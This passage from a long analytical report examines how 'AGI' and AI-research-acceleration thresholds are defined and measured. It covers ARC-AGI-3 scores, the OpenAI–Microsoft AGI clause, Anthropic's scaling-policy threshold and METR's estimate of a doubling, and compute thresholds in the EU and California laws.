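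The Society also separated Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that it then used Astra to formalise and check it. Outside experts had not yet examined the proof when the Society wrote. Even if the proof is correct, citing it as evidence that Astra is AGI credits Astra with another model's work.

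Broader tests showed a smaller improvement than ARC-AGI-3 did. On the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, according to OpenAI's own table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than both, at 65.7. On AutomationBench, Astra more than doubled Sol's score, from 18.1% to 41.4%. So Astra improved greatly at exploring unfamiliar games and at some kinds of work, and either its other abilities improved less or the composite detected the change poorly.

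### Prudence or moving the goalposts?

ARC Prize wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by its measure of action efficiency. With the adapter at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. In the same post, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Critics had some grounds for complaint. ARC Prize had written on its page about the benchmark that people could declare that AGI had arrived once a system matched "the learning efficiency of humans". ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to measure learning efficiency, and Astra had now matched people on it.

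But ARC Prize had made this caveat before seeing Astra's result. When it launched the games, it said that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its definition of AGI is also much broader than the test, because it requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the games all share one format and have fixed rules and definite goals. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, likewise said that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI, and doubted that there would ever be a single test.

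ARC Prize also admitted that it had wrongly expected action efficiency to keep separating AI from people even after AI could solve the games. People who move the goalposts don't usually publish their earlier criteria, so that charge mostly fails on this result.

The objection has more force against the series of tests as a whole. The Foundation's paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" and says new versions of the test must follow as AI improves. That makes sense as a research programme, since a test that every model passes teaches researchers little. But it means no score on any version would establish AGI. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". His remark would be more useful if he had said what evidence would be enough.

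Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. The analysts wrote that he had helped develop one definition of AGI but answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence. The timing favours Marcus, because the bet dates from the end of 2024. Using two standards is harder to defend, because Astra could meet one but not the other, and an opponent needs to know in advance which result Marcus would accept.

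### What was left to definition

People who disagreed about whether Astra was AGI could all accept ARC Prize's table. They could also agree that the model was far better than its predecessor at learning these games and that, with its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the median successful tester. Whether these results made it AGI depended on how they defined the term.

| Meaning of "AGI" | Did Astra meet it? |
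|---|---|
| As efficient as the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games | Yes with the adapter, no in the standard harness |
| Able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Unknown, because the games cover only a small range of skills |
| Able to attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however well (Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google) | Yes, but so could models in 2023 |
| Able to create a $1 billion company (Huang in March) | Nobody had shown it |
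| Able to learn better than people from far less reading (Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher) | No |

Musser reports the views of Agüera y Arcas and Bach in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and observes that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions but has not yet arrived by others.

The first row shows how test conditions become part of a definition. The adapter changed the verdict on Astra, although the model stayed the same. Whether a model is "as efficient as a person on unfamiliar games" can't be judged until someone specifies what it may remember between moves. In its April paper, the Foundation said that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency, averaged across all the private games, and ruled out harnesses for official scores. By those rules, Astra had not beaten it.

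Whether Astra was "efficient" also depends on what is measured. The Foundation deliberately measured efficiency only by counting actions, and Astra beat the baseline on that count. But Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the Foundation paid testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The action count also leaves out what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include. A laboratory studying how systems explore might reasonably ignore both price and training, but an employer choosing between Astra and a person would want to know the price.

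## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Brockman could leave the meaning of AGI open in September 2026 because no payment depended on it any more. Under OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its biggest investor, from 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft would have lost some of its rights if OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies therefore needed a definition they could both apply despite their opposing interests.

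### What a declaration would have ended

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

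The contract's definition nearly matches the one in OpenAI's charter, but the charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a system". The difference could matter because a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one job, might together satisfy the charter, while the contract seems to require a single system that does most of the work itself.

At first the decision was OpenAI's alone. In November 2023 VentureBeat reported, citing the company's website, that the six directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit would determine when it had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. A decision by these directors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, could therefore end Microsoft's claim to the most valuable models.

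Suzy Fulton, a lawyer VentureBeat consulted, called it unusual for a board to make such a finding, but said these directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle, though he warned that Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's. The duty to humanity didn't make the board neutral, because even a director with no shares who cared only about the mission would have had a reason to declare AGI early, to keep a powerful technology out of Microsoft's licence.

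### A test in dollars

In December 2024 The Information reported a further condition that doesn't appear in the companies' public announcements. According to the passage Willison quotes, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled. Documents OpenAI had given investors put that total at about $100 billion. Willison asks whether AGI had simply come to mean $100 billion in profit. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the wording about outperforming humans, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

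The table sets both conditions against the parts of a testable threshold.

| Part | Contract wording of 2019 | Reported profit test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of economically valuable work at which the system beats humans | Profit the systems are able to generate |
| Baseline or reference group | "Humans", with no further detail | None needed |
| Test conditions | "Highly autonomous", with no limit on supervision | None reported |
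| Cut-off | "Most" | About $100 billion |
| Rule for uncertainty | None in the definition | None reported |
| Adjudicator and date | OpenAI's board, with no date | Apparently the same |

The profit test specifies an amount that accountants can measure, but the reported wording refers to the ability to generate those profits, which someone has to forecast, and it sets no time limit. A product that earns $5 billion a year would take 20 years to reach the total, and it's unclear from the wording whether the product has the "ability" in its first year. If only profits already earned counted, OpenAI would have been a long way from meeting the test however good its models became, because it didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

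Profit is also a poor proxy for what a system can do. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's profits would fall even though its own model was just as capable as before. Heavy spending on better models lowers profits too. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, reports that OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and lost nearly $7 billion.

The test makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI couldn't cut off Microsoft until its technology could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were due. That is a reasonable contract condition, and it would have been just as useful under another name.

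### Why honest partners would still disagree

By June 2025 the two companies openly disagreed. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by OODA Loop, Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Futurism's summary of the same report says that Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's future products after a declaration. This conflicts with what a source told The Information in 2024, that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030.

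Each side's belief matched its financial interest, but that is weak evidence that either was insincere. Altman had written publicly in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* cites this alongside a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. Amodei had no stake in the clause, although he also had a company to promote.

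The partners would have clashed even if they had agreed completely about the evidence. Let q be the probability that a system meets the definition. Suppose a company loses L if a real AGI goes undeclared and E if someone wrongly declares one. It does better with a declaration when

q × L > (1 − q) × E

or, rearranged, when q > E/(E + L).

In a hypothetical case, a missed declaration costs OpenAI $4 billion in payments it should have been able to stop, and a mistaken one costs it $1 billion in lost credibility. OpenAI should want a declaration once q, the probability that AGI has been achieved, exceeds 20%. If the costs are reversed for Microsoft, it should want one only above 80%. With q at 50%, the two companies want opposite verdicts even though neither has misread or misreported anything. Any contract that makes declaring too early expensive for one party and declaring too late expensive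 for the other will produce the same kind of gap between their thresholds.

Vague wording makes the gap harder to close, because when "most" could mean most tasks or most jobs, each company can honestly prefer the reading that suits it. The companies changed the adjudicator instead of making the definition more precise. A more precise definition would reduce the problem, but they would have to agree on it when each already knew which version favoured it.

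### The expert panel

On October 28, 2025, the companies announced new terms in a joint statement published by OpenAI (2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The agreement also reduced what depended on the panel's verdict. The right-hand column of the table shows the terms that replaced these in April 2026.

| What Microsoft had | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
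|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to hosting the interface through which developers use it | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

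Microsoft no longer risked losing the models, but a lot of money still depended on the panel. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, each month without a verified AGI was worth about $380 million to Microsoft. Microsoft's incentive to delay was somewhat weaker than this suggests, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI and so would have benefited indirectly from money OpenAI kept. A declaration would also have lifted the agreement's limit on how much computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology.

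An outside panel was a clear improvement on a board that belonged to one of the parties. The deal created a formal procedure, but the announcement contained no technical criteria, so TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* overstated the change when it wrote that the deal had turned AGI into "a formal, technical milestone". As The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out, the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, what it would measure or what AGI meant. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella showed that they didn't share a definition.

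The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause to a US Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". A contract can still work with a term like that. Arbitrators regularly rule on words such as "reasonable", and the losing side accepts the ruling if it trusts the procedure. But arbitrators can draw on earlier cases, and nobody had ruled on AGI before. Panellists would have had to choose a measure first, and their published views on AGI would often have shown in advance which one they would choose. Whoever appointed the panel could therefore have largely decided the result.

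OpenAI also kept control of the timing. Under the published terms, the panel would verify a declaration, so it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. Neither company has announced a declaration or named a panellist, and the public record doesn't show whether the panel ever existed.

### "Unchanged"

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement didn't give the definition, and readers couldn't look it up because the 2019 contract had not yet become public at the trial.

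It is particularly unclear whether the profit test was still in force. The test reportedly referred to the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the October restructuring gave all shareholders the same type of ordinary stock, whose value rises with the company's. A maximum return no longer fits that arrangement, so the test would have needed a fixed dollar figure or new wording to remain in force. The companies haven't said whether they made either change.

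The trial didn't settle the meaning of AGI either. The Information reported in May that the term was "ever-present" in the case but hadn't been discussed directly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that the issue was broken promises and that the case wasn't a technical one.

### Dates in place of a threshold

On April 27, 2026, the companies changed the trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share.

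The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's remarks in September confirmed this.

The companies didn't publish the cap. PitchBook estimates the cap at $38 billion and OpenAI's savings under the new terms at between $70 billion and $97 billion through 2030. If the cap accounts for the whole saving, OpenAI would otherwise have paid Microsoft between $108 billion and $135 billion by then, unless the panel verified AGI first. The estimate depends on forecasts of OpenAI's revenue, but even a much lower figure would have given both companies a strong reason to dispute the panel's verdict.

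In the new deal, OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early and got a ceiling on them. Microsoft accepted the ceiling and lost exclusivity, but no finding about AI could now stop the payments before 2030. In effect, the companies dropped the term "AGI" and bargained directly over what each had wanted from it. They may still disagree about how much OpenAI owes in a given year, but they can settle that from OpenAI's accounts.

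A fixed date doesn't provide all the protection the clause was meant to, however. OpenAI originally described the clause as a way to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity" by excluding it from Microsoft's commercial rights. The October agreement had already weakened that protection by extending Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI, with unspecified "safety guardrails". Under the April terms, the licence runs through 2032 regardless of what the models can do.

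## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced their threshold with dates, but Anthropic still has one. Its voluntary safety policy calls for stronger precautions once AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, the company made two seemingly contradictory statements, a day apart, about whether it had reached that point.

### What counts as a doubling

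Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition is met if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

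Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year on average, and by 12 in its best long stretch. If it now rises by 20, progress is twice the old average but only 1.67 times the old best, so the threshold isn't met.

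The rate of progress in the policy includes gains from added computing power. For the threshold to be met, it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more computing power, more staff or higher general productivity, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This is a fairly weak test of AI's share, because AI needn't have doubled progress by itself and nobody has to prove that it did.

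The word "expect" is even looser. The policy doesn't specify how soon the doubling must come or how certain the forecast must be, and outsiders can't easily check a forecast about unreleased models. But including expectations makes sense because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report calls the doubling a "potential early warning" of an effective scaleup of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a year. With the policy's example baseline, that would be three to ten years of progress in one year.

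Anthropic itself decides whether its threshold has been met. The most obvious omission from the threshold is a rule for handling uncertainty, which any testable threshold needs and which the company needed by August.

### Why the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. One level was full automation of entry-level research, and the other was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised this threshold in April and again in July.

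The July revision addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, and progress would fall to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided not to count this, because a steady trend may just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

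In an August review of the changes, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new wording on AI research "harder to parse but fine", and objected mainly to how companies treat such rules. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The original idea was that a company would commit to a rule in advance and honour it even if it later thought the case "should not count". Mowshowitz accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but wants a much higher bar for changing one, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

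The dates give this complaint some support. The July wording took effect a week before July 15, the cut-off date for the models covered in the August report. But Anthropic published its reason with the change, which excluded the case where the pace stays steady only because of AI. The company's 2026 figures show the pace rising instead. Bad faith is therefore an unconvincing explanation, though a second baseline could still change the verdict when the estimate is close to 2.

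Judging that a model has passed the threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.4 instead lists work Anthropic plans to do, such as ambitious security projects and keeping logs of all critical AI development. It also requires an outside review when a risk report covers models past the threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. It argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

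### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In May, METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report, from February, for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The August report addressed this, saying that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

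On November 5, METR published its conclusions in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the public sentence matched the central estimate but didn't indicate that the company thought the true figure might be above 2. Anthropic could have disclosed that possibility without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

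### What METR found in October

The same day, METR released a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

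The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

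The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with these models included, one can no longer argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old pace, as one could from public models alone. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

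METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the baseline. That is enough for the policy, which requires only a substantial contribution, but it would fail a rule that required AI to double the rate by itself. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

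METR's "twice" also differs slightly from the policy's "double". METR studied well-specified tasks, while the policy is about capabilities as a whole. METR's baseline is a fixed period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, so progress could be twice that rate without being twice the company's fastest earlier pace.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose where a redaction mattered but not what it removed, and said this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

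There are still reasons to give weight to METR's judgment. METR took no payment, had sole control of its conclusions and, according to Mowshowitz, hadn't expected to find much acceleration. A second evaluator with the same access could show whether the result depends on who interprets the evidence.

### Why twice the progress takes more than twice the speed

Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's report and the policy. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. The conclusion is reasonable if METR's baseline is close to the policy's. It is stronger if judged by the word "expect", because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

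Cotra also argues that the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. In the policy's example, computing power triples every year with or without AI. Algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so to reach an 81-fold gain they would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three years' normal progress. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

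But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so faster work doesn't translate fully into faster discovery. If labour and computing power matter equally, discovery speeds up only with the square root of labour:

labour speed-up = (algorithm speed-up)²

Speeding up progress by a factor of two to three therefore requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers now need to work perhaps ten times as fast.

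In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold figure, but the match adds little support because Cotra calls that figure very uncertain and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The argument is more useful for explaining how a researcher who reports working 12 times as fast and an evaluator who finds progress only twice as fast may both be right, since they are measuring different things.

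### Acting on an estimate of 1.97

How likely was it that the true acceleration in July exceeded 2? The answer requires some assumptions. Suppose that 1.97 is the median estimate, that the logarithm of the true value follows a normal distribution, and that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers 95% of the possibilities. METR gave that range for October and didn't call it a 95% interval, so the calculation is only an illustration. The standard deviation of the logarithm is

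σ = ln(3/1.3) / 3.92 ≈ 0.213

and the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is

1 − Φ(ln(2/1.97) / σ) ≈ 47%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result for other estimates with the same spread.

| Estimated acceleration | Chance that the true value exceeds 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5% |
| 1.7 | 22% |
| 1.97 | 47% |
| 2.3 | 74% |
| 2.8 | 94% |

The width of the range hardly affects the chance of exceeding 2 for the 1.97 estimate. If 1.3 to 3 covered only 80% of the possibilities, that chance would be 48%. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high matters more. If the company thought there was a 60% chance that the true value was below 1.97, the chance of exceeding 2 would fall to about 37%.

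Waiting for a better measurement probably wouldn't help. With an estimate of 1.97, Anthropic would need a standard error below 1% to be 95% sure that the true value was less than 2. Much of the spread in METR's figures comes from the choice of analysis, so running the same benchmarks again wouldn't remove it.

A policy therefore needs a rule for acting without knowing whether the company has crossed the threshold. The reasoning is the same as for declaring AGI under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Acting makes sense when the chance of a real doubling exceeds E/(E + L), where E is the harm from a false alarm and L is the harm from missing a real doubling. If that chance is 47%, Anthropic should act unless a false alarm would do at least about nine-tenths as much harm as a miss.

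A false alarm that leads only to better logs or an outside review surely does much less harm than that. Delaying development is harder to judge, because a needless delay could let a less careful company take the lead. These differences are a good reason to have several cut-offs instead of one. If a false alarm for some measure does a quarter as much harm as a miss, the measure is worth taking above a 20% chance, which in this example means once the estimate reaches about 1.7. The policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

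Anthropic could also set the burden of proof in advance. For example, the policy could treat the threshold as met unless the company is at least 80% confident that progress is below double the baseline rate. With the same spread, estimates of 1.97 and 1.7 would then both count as crossing it. Some readers would find that too cautious, but they could argue about the 80% before anyone had seen the result.

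### Met and not met, a day apart

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's safety document, said that the model hadn't met it. An amended S-1 the next day said that Anthropic had met it. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

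Both statements can be true because the policy says "observe or expect". Suppose Anthropic measured progress up to Mythos 5.2 at 1.8 times the baseline rate, and forecast that its next models would bring the rate to 2.2. The observed progress would fall short of the threshold, but the expected progress would meet it. People who quote only one of the two documents could accuse the company of exaggeration or denial, but they would be overlooking the difference between an observation and a forecast.

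The policy's wording makes this confusion easy. It requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers "highly capable" models, and it defines a model as highly capable if it crosses the research threshold. But the pace of progress is a property of a company over a period of time, not of a single model. If Anthropic expects a doubling that its current models haven't yet shown, it can reasonably say that it has met the threshold but has no highly capable model, so the review requirement may not apply yet. The promise to delay development if Anthropic is in the lead is broader, because it also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop".

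It would be clearer to report the rate observed so far, with its range, separately from the rate expected by a stated date, with a probability. Outsiders could later check the forecast even if they couldn't see the evidence for it.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress hadn't sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. FutureSearch notes that Argon's model card lists Google DeepMind's own thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

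In an interview published on November 29 in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This can be consistent with the steady index in the October report, because he was describing what caused the progress and the index measures how fast it was. AI could be doing much of the work at Google while other sources of progress slow down, a case that Anthropic's July revision excludes. The pace may also have picked up after October.

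The two companies probably aren't measuring the same thing. Each uses its own index, and METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions behind the scale. The same progress could therefore look like a doubling on one index and a steady trend on another.

A ratio also depends on how fast a company was improving before. If one company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and another's by 18, and both now rise by 20, the first has doubled its pace and the second has sped up by 11%. Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 may have raised its ratio in this way. METR's lower figure of 1.4 with all developers included would fit that explanation, but it doesn't show how fast Google in particular was improving.

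The amount of code that AI writes doesn't explain the difference. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, and AI also wrote most of Google's production code. Yet one company's measured progress roughly doubled while the other's stayed on trend. To find out whether their rates really differ, an evaluator would have to score both companies' models, including unreleased ones, on one index over the same period.

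## Training compute and perplexity as substitutes for capability

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and could give only a rough range for how much AI progress had sped up. By contrast, a developer can estimate in a minute how many arithmetic operations it will take to train a model. Several AI laws use that number, called *training compute*, to decide which models to regulate. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another easily calculated number, perplexity, as a basis for limits on AI development. Both numbers are proxies for what a model can do, which is what people mainly worry about.

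### Two legal lines

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company that trains a model above that threshold becomes a "frontier developer" and must publish a report when it releases such a model.

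The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European line and below the Californian one. A model of this size would cross the first line after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the second after about 42 trillion.

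Companies usually keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can roughly estimate it from the hardware. A comment on the forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* does this for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If 100,000 chips that together perform 10²⁰ operations a second ran for three months at 40% of full speed, they would have done about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Legislators had good reasons to choose this number. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, so legal duties can begin before anyone can test the model. Small companies can't afford enough compute to exceed the threshold by accident, and nobody has to agree on a benchmark. But Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws also relied on an assumption that more capable AI would come from larger training runs.

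### Capable models below the line

That assumption has weakened. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. In *distillation*, a small model gains some of a large model's ability by learning from its outputs, without repeating its training. It's debatable whether the large model's operations should count towards the small model's total, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* acknowledges that training compute is hard to pin down. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question. On a well-known mathematics contest, using 100 times as much computing per answer typically raises a score from about 20% to 80%, and none of that extra computing counts as training.

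GPT-4.5 illustrated the problem in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored higher on Epoch AI's capability index by about as much as the best models typically gain in a year.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish provided stronger evidence on December 4, 2026, when he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A reply to that post rightly cautions that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable,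 may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

McCandlish also argued that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because of the 10²⁶ threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than its rivals'. But a lower threshold would also go out of date. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold every year, as in the example in Anthropic's safety policy, lowering the threshold tenfold compensates for about two years of progress.

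The best defence of these laws is that compute is only a first filter, which selects models for a closer look. The closer look can correct false alarms, but nobody examines the models the filter misses. This is a reason to set the threshold low and to let someone add models by hand. The EU's Act allows for both kinds of error, since a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk and the Commission can designate one below it. California's law provides no way to add a model below 10²⁶ operations, though a state agency must recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

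McCandlish's disclosure is more damaging to international agreements. As backslashN observes, many proposals assume that governments could control dangerous AI by monitoring the largest chip clusters. That works only while smaller clusters can't train such models.

### OpenAI's proposal

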